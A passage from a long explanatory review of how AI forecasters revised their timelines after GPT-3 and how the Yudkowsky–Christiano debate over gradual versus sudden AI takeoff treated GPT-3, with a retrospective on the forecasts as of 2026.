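Another commenter raised their probability that scaling current techniques would lead to superintelligence from under 30% to over 60%, which multiplies the odds by at least 3.5. This person had tried several ways of getting GPT-2 to do basic arithmetic, and all had failed. They also cited GPT-3's reasoning and the jumps that dxu had listed. Most of those jumps are weak evidence, so the update depends heavily on arithmetic. A third person in the same discussion gave a 10% chance of reaching human-level AI merely by scaling up existing designs. They had all read about the same results, and they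 disagreed much more about what scaling could eventually achieve than about whether it had worked so far.

### Irpan's ten years

Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher who works on robots, gave the most detailed dated revision. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. The table shows the years by which he expected AGI with a given probability, including his revision in Irpan (2024).

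| Chance of AGI | 2015 forecast | August 2020 forecast | January 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | Not given | Not given | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

Between 2015 and 2020, Irpan raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2045 from 10% to 50%. That multiplies the odds by 9, more than either of Kokotajlo's updates. But his chance of AGI by 2050 rose only from 50% to about 58%, assuming a straight line between the dates he gave, which multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The two results differ because his 2015 forecast put 40% of the probability in the five years from 2045 to 2050. In 2020 he called the shape of that forecast "absurdly skewed", so some of the ninefold change was a correction of his own mistake.

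It is also hard to say how much of the change was due to GPT-3. He had revised his figures before people started playing with the model, though he doesn't say whether he did so before the paper came out. GPT-3 prompted him to write the post, but he didn't think it was, by itself, "a reason to radically adjust" what he believed possible. He gave several other reasons:

- He had forgotten to allow for better research tools, which make every later project easier.
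- He had expected a shortage of human labels to hold back larger models, but methods that learn from unlabelled data had improved faster than he expected.
- He now attributed 65% of progress to compute and 35% to new ideas, instead of half to each.

Transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned on one task for another, had progressed more slowly than he expected, which moved his estimate the other way. He chose the actual years by "gut feeling".

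In 2024 Irpan recalled that he had started to believe in faster progress in 2020 mainly because the scaling hypothesis had "real weight behind it". His 2020 post discusses scaling at length, but as one of several reasons. In his next revision, after ChatGPT, he tripled the odds he gave to AGI by 2035. He did not change his 50% date, reasoning that AGI would come fairly soon if scaling kept working and take a long time if it stopped.

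### Estimates from a single date

In August 2020, *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020) asked LessWrong users to post a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AGI. The combined distribution, weighted by the votes each answer had received, had a median of June 2047. Respondents used different definitions, and almost all gave only their current view. A later review, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, listed "What updates did people make?" as an open question.

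One respondent thought that "lots of people have updated too much on GPT-3" and that current methods still lacked key insights. Another described a route to AGI through larger transformers and two design breakthroughs, and said that he would have laughed at it five months earlier. A third had barely changed their estimate in 2020, then added a note in March 2022 that many hours of conversation about the scaling hypothesis had shortened it.

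Other forecasts rested on methods or arguments that GPT-3's results could not affect. One forecaster relied mainly on the rule that something has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. AI research began in 1956, so in 2020 the rule gave a median date for AGI of 2084, and it would have given the same date if GPT-3 had failed completely. Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models and the hardware for them, argued that physical limits on chips and networks made AGI impossible on classical computers. He had held this view for five years, and a better language model was not evidence against it.

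Ajeya Cotra's draft report on "biological anchors", published that September, is the most elaborate forecast of the period. It uses comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and when someone could afford that much. Cotra explains the model's structure in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). The report gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, according to Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

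Those figures can't measure the effect of GPT-3 without an estimate from each forecaster before May 2020. Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, so GPT-3 appeared near the end of it. Her own probabilities also "bounced around quite a lot", so a single earlier figure might have reflected only what she thought that week. Irpan's median was only five years earlier than hers, although he disliked forecasts based on the computing power of the brain. Their estimates aren't fully independent, since he thanked her for comments on his draft.

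In 2020, Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, had questions about general AI. Participants in the LessWrong thread used it for definitions and comparison. One respondent said that his estimate assuming current methods are enough, 2028 to 2045, was closer to the Metaculus forecast than his overall estimate was. This comparison doesn't show whether the Metaculus forecast moved after the paper in May or the public samples in July.

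### Had anyone made a forecast that GPT-3 could test?

GPT-3's results can test a forecast only if they could prove it wrong. The forecast would need to include a specific ability and either the model size required for it or the date it would appear.

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues came fairly close to a forecast that could be tested against GPT-3. It asked when AI would reach particular milestones, and the median answers for writing a good high-school history essay and simple Python programs fell in the mid-2020s. But GPT-3's passable paragraphs in 2020 neither confirmed nor refuted dates several years away, and the survey didn't ask what a language model of a given size would do. Its headline estimate, a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2061, was even harder to test against GPT-3. The dated milestones in such surveys can still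 prove wrong. *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that experts surveyed in 2023 didn't expect AI to manage simple Python programming until 2025, although it could probably already do so.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen concludes from the lack of testable forecasts that AI researchers "have no coherent model of how AI progress happens", can't explain why GPT-3 was possible, and don't learn from their failed predictions. He considers their reassurances about AI risk worthless because researchers would offer the same ones whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher was willing to publicly predict what models with 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters would be able to do.

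He makes exceptions for a few early believers. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that computers cheap enough for ordinary researchers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had long expected AGI around 2028. Both forecasts look better after GPT-3, but GPT-3 could not have disproved either one. A training run that cost millions of dollars is a poor test of a prediction about computers costing about $1,000, and Legg's date was still eight years away.

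Branwen's criticism is fair to people who had confidently ruled out such progress and then carried on as before, but less fair to the field as a whole. OpenAI's researchers had a model of progress that predicted the loss well, and a model can be coherent without predicting scores on individual tasks. When dxu accused nostalgebraist of having had no concrete predictions, nostalgebraist compared himself to a dog owner who criticizes a study of whether dogs feel empathy. The owner may doubt the study's methods while being quite sure that dogs feel empathy. This explains why nostalgebraist was unimpressed, but it isn't a prediction that could have turned out wrong.

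A better reply came from Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher, in the August thread. *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* includes his estimate of a 25% chance that scaling and combining existing techniques would produce AGI, which he split into three stages:

| Stage | Chance of success, given the earlier stages | Time needed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with human-level language ability | 3/4 | 1.5 to 4.5 years (2.5) |
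| Ability to interpret pictures and video | 2/3 | 2 to 6 more years (4) |
| Ability to act, for example by navigating web pages | 1/2 | 0 to 6 more years (2) |

For the first stage, Perez specified up to 1,000 times GPT-3's parameters, plus design tricks worth another factor of 100. This is close to the kind of statement that Branwen complained, four months later, almost nobody would make.

Branwen also looked ahead, extending the loss curve to calculate that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to about 1.24. He took this for a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he thought had halved the loss from about 3.3. But the 3.3 is in bits (base-2 logarithms), while the 1.73 is in nats (natural logarithms). In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, so GPT-3 lowered it by 25%, and the next step would lower it by 28%. The correction strengthens his case for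 expecting more from scaling. When asked what a model with that loss could do, however, he answered "I don't know". If having a model of progress requires forecasting specific abilities, he lacked one too.

### The forecasts in 2026

Kokotajlo's five-year period ended in May 2025 without transformative AI in the usual sense, so his earlier estimate of 20% was slightly closer to the outcome than his revised 30%. One miss at 30% is weak evidence about his judgement. Events have supported the claim he had raised to 90% much better, since companies have trained models with over a thousand times GPT-3's compute and the models have kept improving.

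In *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo put his median for AGI at about 2035. He reasoned that companies could already pay for AGI if it took less than 100,000 times more compute, but that a factor of more than ten million would require new ideas. A year later he moved the median to 2030 but gave less probability to the years before 2025, because he had learned how much engineering and how many new chip factories the largest runs would need. A later commenter wrote that the thread's "33% by 2026" forecast "is looking pretty good". As of October 2026, no system is generally accepted as human-level AGI, which is consistent with a 33% forecast.

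Perez's timetable has held up well, and part of it was too cautious. His medians were early 2027 for a model that could both use language at a human level and interpret images, and 2029 for the whole sequence. In January 2024, Irpan wrote that GPT-4V and Google's Gemini already handled vision. Companies now sell agents that navigate web pages, though it is debatable whether they do so intelligently enough to complete the last stage.

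Dettmers thought that a further hundredfold gain was realistic and that better network designs might add another factor of 10 to 100, for a combined gain of 1,000 to 10,000 times. Training compute had grown 1,600-fold by July 2025, which is well above his first figure and within the combined range. Branwen had calculated, in what he called an irresponsible extrapolation, that matching human text prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Someone would reach that in 2027 at the fastest growth rate OpenAI had measured, but growth has been far too slow for that.

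The first of Irpan's dates, 2028, hasn't arrived, but he could check a more specific mistake sooner. In 2020 he guessed that giving a next-word predictor anything like intent would be "much, much more difficult than it sounds". Four years later, he conceded that fine-tuning on examples of instructions had been enough to make models act as if they followed a user's intent. With that training, a model of 1.5 billion parameters outperformed the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. He had also described a future in which a popular AI product paid for ever larger models, and judged it unlikely because so much had to go right. After ChatGPT, he wrote that everything he had thought unlikely had come true.

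The 2036 date in Cotra's forecast is still ten years away, and the forecasters still disagree despite further evidence. In *AI Timelines*, a later discussion, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI each estimated how long it would take before AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

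## GPT-3 in the 2021 debate over gradual or sudden progress

Forecasters who agree on when AI will match people can still disagree about whether progress will be gradual or sudden. In a gradual takeoff, each AI system is somewhat more capable than the last, and AI's economic effects grow for years before any system is far beyond human ability. In a sudden takeoff, the important abilities arrive within months or even hours, and are hard to predict from earlier trends. GPT-3 became a test case because people could describe it as an example of either kind of progress.

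The argument is older than GPT-3. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson publicly debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on each other's work over decades, while Yudkowsky expected a far more abrupt change. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued for a view closer to Hanson's in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds".

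Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and he put recent growth at 3 to 4%. In September 2021 Yudkowsky commented on the essay passage by passage, then argued with Christiano in an online chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript that November, and the discussion of GPT-3 continued in the comments.

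Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He accepted that powerful AI would have predecessors with most of the same technology, but thought they might have almost none of its effects. His example was a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next, and a tiny, continuous change makes the difference between a reaction that dies out and one that explodes. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size over 10,000 generations, but if they lead to 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold.

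### What they said about GPT-3

Yudkowsky brought up GPT-3 as evidence. He thought the people who found essays like Christiano's convincing were the same people who had been "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2" (AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins). He also said that one could look at the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and see many abilities appear at the same time.

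Christiano thought this was condescending and wrong. He replied in the comments that GPT-3 felt "much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's", where "mainline" means the course of events a person considers most likely. Yudkowsky answered that being unsurprised afterwards isn't enough, and that a forecaster should make the prediction beforehand, preferably in public. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI and worked on GPT-3, for clearly predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3.

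By this standard, neither earns much credit, since neither pointed to a forecast of GPT-3 that he had made before May 2020. Yudkowsky did admit he had been wrong in one way. He thought events from 2015 to 2020 had gone even further in his direction, and away from Hanson's, than he had expected.

Yudkowsky was less one-sided when Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked whether GPT-3's abilities favoured Christiano's view. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he calls them "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which he thought was close to Christiano's. The concession fits his view that humans have a core of general reasoning that chimpanzees lack, and that a fairly small change in the brain took our ancestors from chipping flint to building nuclear plants. GPT-3 had become broad in another way, by absorbing shallow patterns from a huge amount of text, and he considered it less deeply general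 than a chimpanzee. Its breadth counted against Hanson's expectation of separate systems for separate fields. But it also showed that a system could become broad without the core, and Christiano's gradual path depends on such systems being useful.

### The case for calling it gradual

GPT-3's loss supports the case for gradual progress, because it stayed within about 2% of the January 2020 trend. Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions, argued in the comments that GPT-3 wasn't far ahead even when progress was measured over time. He had charted the record perplexities on the Penn Treebank. He called GPT-3's result a discontinuity, but not a shocking one, because ordinary progress would have reached it in another year or two.

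Gwern Branwen objected that GPT-3's impact had "nothing whatsoever to do with" its perplexity on the Penn Treebank. Nobody uses a language model for its perplexity. One reply was that perplexity often tracks things people do care about. For example, when Google tested a chatbot, human ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. This is a good answer for conversation and would also work for TriviaQA, but it doesn't work for three-digit addition. The same reply included the caveat that arithmetic might be an exception.

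Two earlier models, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, were between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in size. Christiano's main claim about takeoff is that earlier systems will have done "practically the same thing" as any dangerous system, but more slowly or less well. The 13-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 series fits this claim quite well on quiz questions and translation.

Yudkowsky objected that predecessors often lack the impact of what follows them. He asked which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Turing-NLG is a reasonable example for his side, because it came out three months before GPT-3, used nearly the same design, and attracted far less attention. But Microsoft hadn't let the public try prompts on it, and the LAMBADA results suggest that a model of that size would have done better with examples in the prompt. The difference in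 impact may therefore have had more to do with how companies tested and released their models than with what the models could do.

The size of OpenAI's lead is harder for Christiano to explain. Yudkowsky took Christiano's view to rule out one project spending $1 billion on the crucial approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much compute as Turing-NLG, so something like this had just happened with language models on a smaller scale. Christiano's answer, given about AlphaGo, was that big jumps are easiest where people haven't spent much money yet. He expected companies to be spending so much by the time AI became dangerous that nobody could pull far ahead. That can explain GPT-3, but it also makes GPT-3 a poor guide to the later period they were arguing about. If there was an overhang in 2020, as Andy Jones had argued, Christiano's argument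 depended on companies using it up before the technology became more important.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about AlphaGo for the same reason. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of the strength of chess programs over time, and whether the arrival of neural networks would stand out on it. In the first conversation, Christiano had attributed AlphaGo's lead to a large laboratory entering a field in which individual programmers had held the records, and estimated the jump at a few years of progress.

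The last part of the gradualist case is that GPT-3 had a modest economic effect when it came out. Christiano explained why this matters with the example of Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that writes programs, which OpenAI had just released. He thought the first version was still not useful and each doubling in scale would make it somewhat better. Whether people experience a jump then depends on when someone builds the first version. Its value can grow gradually if they build it while it is nearly useless, but appears all at once if they wait until the technology is powerful enough to be worth a fortune. GPT-3's few-shot prompting came early, when it was impressive but often too unreliable to sell.

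Yudkowsky replied that economic effects are a bad measure because regulation and slow adoption hold them back. His example was that designing a vaccine can take a day, but getting permission to sell it takes much longer. A powerful AI might therefore earn little before the world ends. This argument is reasonable for medicine or housing but much weaker for GPT-3, which OpenAI sold to software developers with hardly any regulation. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex.

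Another commenter, Vaniver, had a better objection. If GPT-3 was the first language model to make money, a graph of revenue would stay at zero for years and start rising shortly after GPT-3 appeared, while the graph of perplexity showed nothing unusual. To predict the change, someone would have needed to know how low perplexity must be before customers will pay. Barnett answered that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue, so this kind of jump doesn't distinguish AI from other technologies. Vaniver agreed that revenue would probably grow smoothly afterwards, but thought the points where trends start and stop are the most informative part of a graph. For example, nobody could have used a smooth curve for the value of horses to predict when the car would arrive.

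### The case for calling it sudden

Branwen made the best argument on the other side, although he was arguing with Barnett and not defending Yudkowsky's whole view. He imagined someone questioning a forecaster who extrapolates loss curves. The forecaster can always extend the curve, but can't say at what loss a model will be able to hack computers, when learning from examples will appear, or how much money the next small improvement will bring in. Branwen wrote that even OpenAI's researchers couldn't have said in 2015 that interesting behaviour would start at about a billion parameters and become much more impressive at about 100 billion.

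Barnett replied that he found it a bit suspicious that the continuous quantities were easy to measure and the supposedly discontinuous ones weren't. He also asked for evidence of how those abilities had progressed before GPT-3, since nobody can identify a break in a trend without knowing the trend. Schaeffer and colleagues' later objection to exact-match scoring only partly supports his doubt, because GPT-3's performance on addition was still hard to forecast after changing the measure.

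Barnett also replied that failing to predict something is only damaging if you tried. He hadn't seen Christiano or anyone who thought like him claim that GPT-3's abilities were impossible or unlikely. Edouard Harris answered that the lack of attempts was informative. Being able to work out a model's abilities from its size would be very valuable for both business and safety. If people who believed in smooth trends weren't using them to do this, it was probably because it was too difficult. Harris allowed that OpenAI might be an exception, since it had in effect predicted large gains when it paid to train the model.

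That exception is fair, but it was a bet that larger models would be better, with no prediction of what they would be better at. One commenter compared this with Moore's law. Nobody in its early days could have calculated how many transistors a chip would need before someone invented the iPhone, but the trend was still extremely useful because it implied that more surprises were coming. Similarly, someone who knew only how far GPT-3's loss had fallen could infer that something important was happening, without knowing what.

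Branwen also wrote that trends happen "until they stop", and he thought GPT-3 was important because this trend had not stopped. He thinks of progress as a stack of S-curves, in which each method improves quickly and then levels off. A long trend continues only if someone finds the next method in time. Before AlphaGo, programs based on an older kind of search had stopped improving much at Go, and they still can't beat the best human players. People who say afterwards that AlphaGo merely continued the trend overlook the discovery that kept it going.

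Another commenter, awenonian, noticed a problem with this picture. If methods arrive independently of each other, a powerful one should sometimes come before a weaker one, and the trend should then jump. Regular trends suggest that something else, such as the available computing power, limits how far each new method can get. The objection hardly matters for GPT-3, which didn't need a new method because it used almost the same design as GPT-2. The question was whether making the model larger would keep improving it.

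Yudkowsky thought that people can always draw a straight line through the past once they know which graph to draw. Branwen asked who had predicted in 2018 that a model like GPT-2 would do what it did at 1.5 billion parameters, and that few-shot learning would follow with further scaling. Barnett couldn't name anyone. But he pointed out that if Christiano's advice is to extrapolate trends, a trend that continues is evidence for that advice. It would therefore be odd to count GPT-3 against Christiano for continuing the trend.

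Kaplan and colleagues had published the curve for the loss before GPT-3's release, so the charge of hindsight is wrong there. It is mostly right about few-shot learning, because all the curves that make few-shot progress look orderly include GPT-3's results from May 2020.

In the comments, RomanS described preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a broader set of tasks. The average score seemed to rise slowly up to about 10 billion parameters and then much faster, and RomanS thought a sudden takeoff might begin like this. Lukas Finnveden answered that contributors may have preferred tasks that were too hard for small models but on which large ones improved quickly, which would make the average rise faster at larger sizes. He saw no such acceleration in GPT-3's own tests apart from arithmetic. Epoch AI later found a fairly smooth S-curve for BIG-Bench, which supports his caution.

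### What would have counted against each side

A result favors one view over another only if that view made it more likely. Christiano came closest to saying what would have surprised him. He said he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, though a factor of ten wouldn't surprise him in a case that people had picked because it worked well. The 2022 estimate for GPT-3's total compute was $49 million, so by this rule he should have been surprised if GPT-3 had quickly become worth several billion dollars. A text-prediction loss far from the earlier curve would also have been some evidence against his view.

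Neither happened, which mildly supports his view. But he stated this rule in September 2021, sixteen months after the GPT-3 paper. His prediction about world output was made in advance, but it can't distinguish his view from Yudkowsky's here, because both expected a language model in 2020 to have no visible effect on output.

It is much harder to say what could have counted against Yudkowsky's view. If the scaling trend had stopped in 2020, he could have said that language models lacked the core of general intelligence. When it continued and new abilities appeared, he said reality was jumpier than his opponents thought. He was open about this with Codex, saying he'd have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. His confident claims were about what happens once AI is far more powerful, and he compared the period before that to atmospheric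 turbulence.

Christiano replied that a view like this may still be right about the end, but that its supporters then shouldn't claim GPT-3 proved them right. He is correct, because GPT-3 can't be strong evidence for a theory that allowed for any result in 2020.

He also suggested a way to make such cases count. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising developments a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%, and that the five are independent. If none of them happens, the result favours Christiano:

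```
(0.95 ÷ 0.80)^5 ≈ 2.4
```

If exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky:

```
(0.20 ÷ 0.05) × (0.80 ÷ 0.95)^4 ≈ 2.0
```

Even with clear forecasts, one case like GPT-3 among five candidates would only have shifted the odds by a factor of two. Without forecasts, nobody can say what the factor was, or list the surprises that might have happened in 2020 but didn't. People remember GPT-3 because it was impressive, so it is a poor guide to how often such advances happen.

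### Positions in between

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, took a middle position in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts from early 2022. The title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson about how large systems behave in ways that their parts do not. One of Steinhardt's examples is uranium, which starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. He expected AI systems to keep developing qualitatively new behaviour as they grew, which is the part of Yudkowsky's view that GPT-3 supports best. But he argued that findings from today's systems often apply surprisingly well to later ones, so experiments are still useful even when researchers can't use them to foresee everything.

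This view fits GPT-3 better than either extreme. GPT-3's loss, training recipe and much of its behaviour carried over from smaller models, but reliable addition did not. The comparison with uranium is limited, though, because physicists can calculate how much uranium a chain reaction needs, and nobody had an equivalent calculation for how many parameters addition needs. Forecasters therefore can't use the idea that more is different alone to predict when a new ability will appear.

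A commenter on Yudkowsky and Christiano gave numerical estimates for a similar view, expecting at least two cases in 2022, and at least 100 by 2030, in which making a model 100 times larger would improve its abilities more than proportionally. The commenter thought a takeoff would be one especially large case that set off others, with perhaps a one in three chance that the others followed within days. The commenter guessed that this view was closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's.

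Sudden gains on single tasks don't necessarily make progress sudden overall. Another commenter, ESRogs, explained that most work in the real world requires many different skills. When a model suddenly becomes good at one skill, another becomes the bottleneck. A model that learns to add numbers perfectly may still be a poor bookkeeper if it often misreads invoices. Its usefulness would then rise less abruptly than its arithmetic score, unless many skills improved at the same time. Yudkowsky expected the core of general intelligence to bring such broad improvement. In a 2021 essay, nostalgebraist instead expected larger models mainly to become more dependable at what small ones already did.

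### What the debate looks like in 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano could not use GPT-3 to settle their debate, so they looked for a forecast on which they disagreed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would perform well enough for a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

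Yudkowsky therefore won, but he had given the outcome only about twice the odds that Christiano had. The details are less favourable to him, because DeepMind's systems had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, and in 2025 both companies' models only just reached gold and failed on the last problem. Christiano had suspected that Yudkowsky would expect an AI that got that far to jump well past the human level.

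Some of Christiano's other predictions have held up better. He expected that a series of coding assistants would start out poor and improve until they made programming much faster, and that AI would take over AI research gradually. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They show the stage of partial automation that Christiano expected, though at this rate it may not last long.

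Christiano's prediction about the chip company Nvidia has held up less well. He expected competition to bring down its high prices, because his view depends on nobody keeping a large lead in a field where others are investing heavily. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $96 billion. Revenue doesn't measure markup, and Christiano said only that the lead would go eventually, but five years later it is still hard to see that happening.

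In the 2022 retrospective on GPT-3, Gwern expected "further patchiness and abruptness" in what AI can do and how companies deploy it, along with at least one development that nobody saw coming. He suggested it might be in mathematics, since automated theorem proving looked close to a sudden improvement. In his notes from 2025, he decided that the unexpected development had probably been ChatGPT. The model itself had improved only somewhat, but people reacted to it abruptly. He compared its release to the 1957 launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States, because it panicked the large technology companies and led Google to merge its two main AI laboratories.
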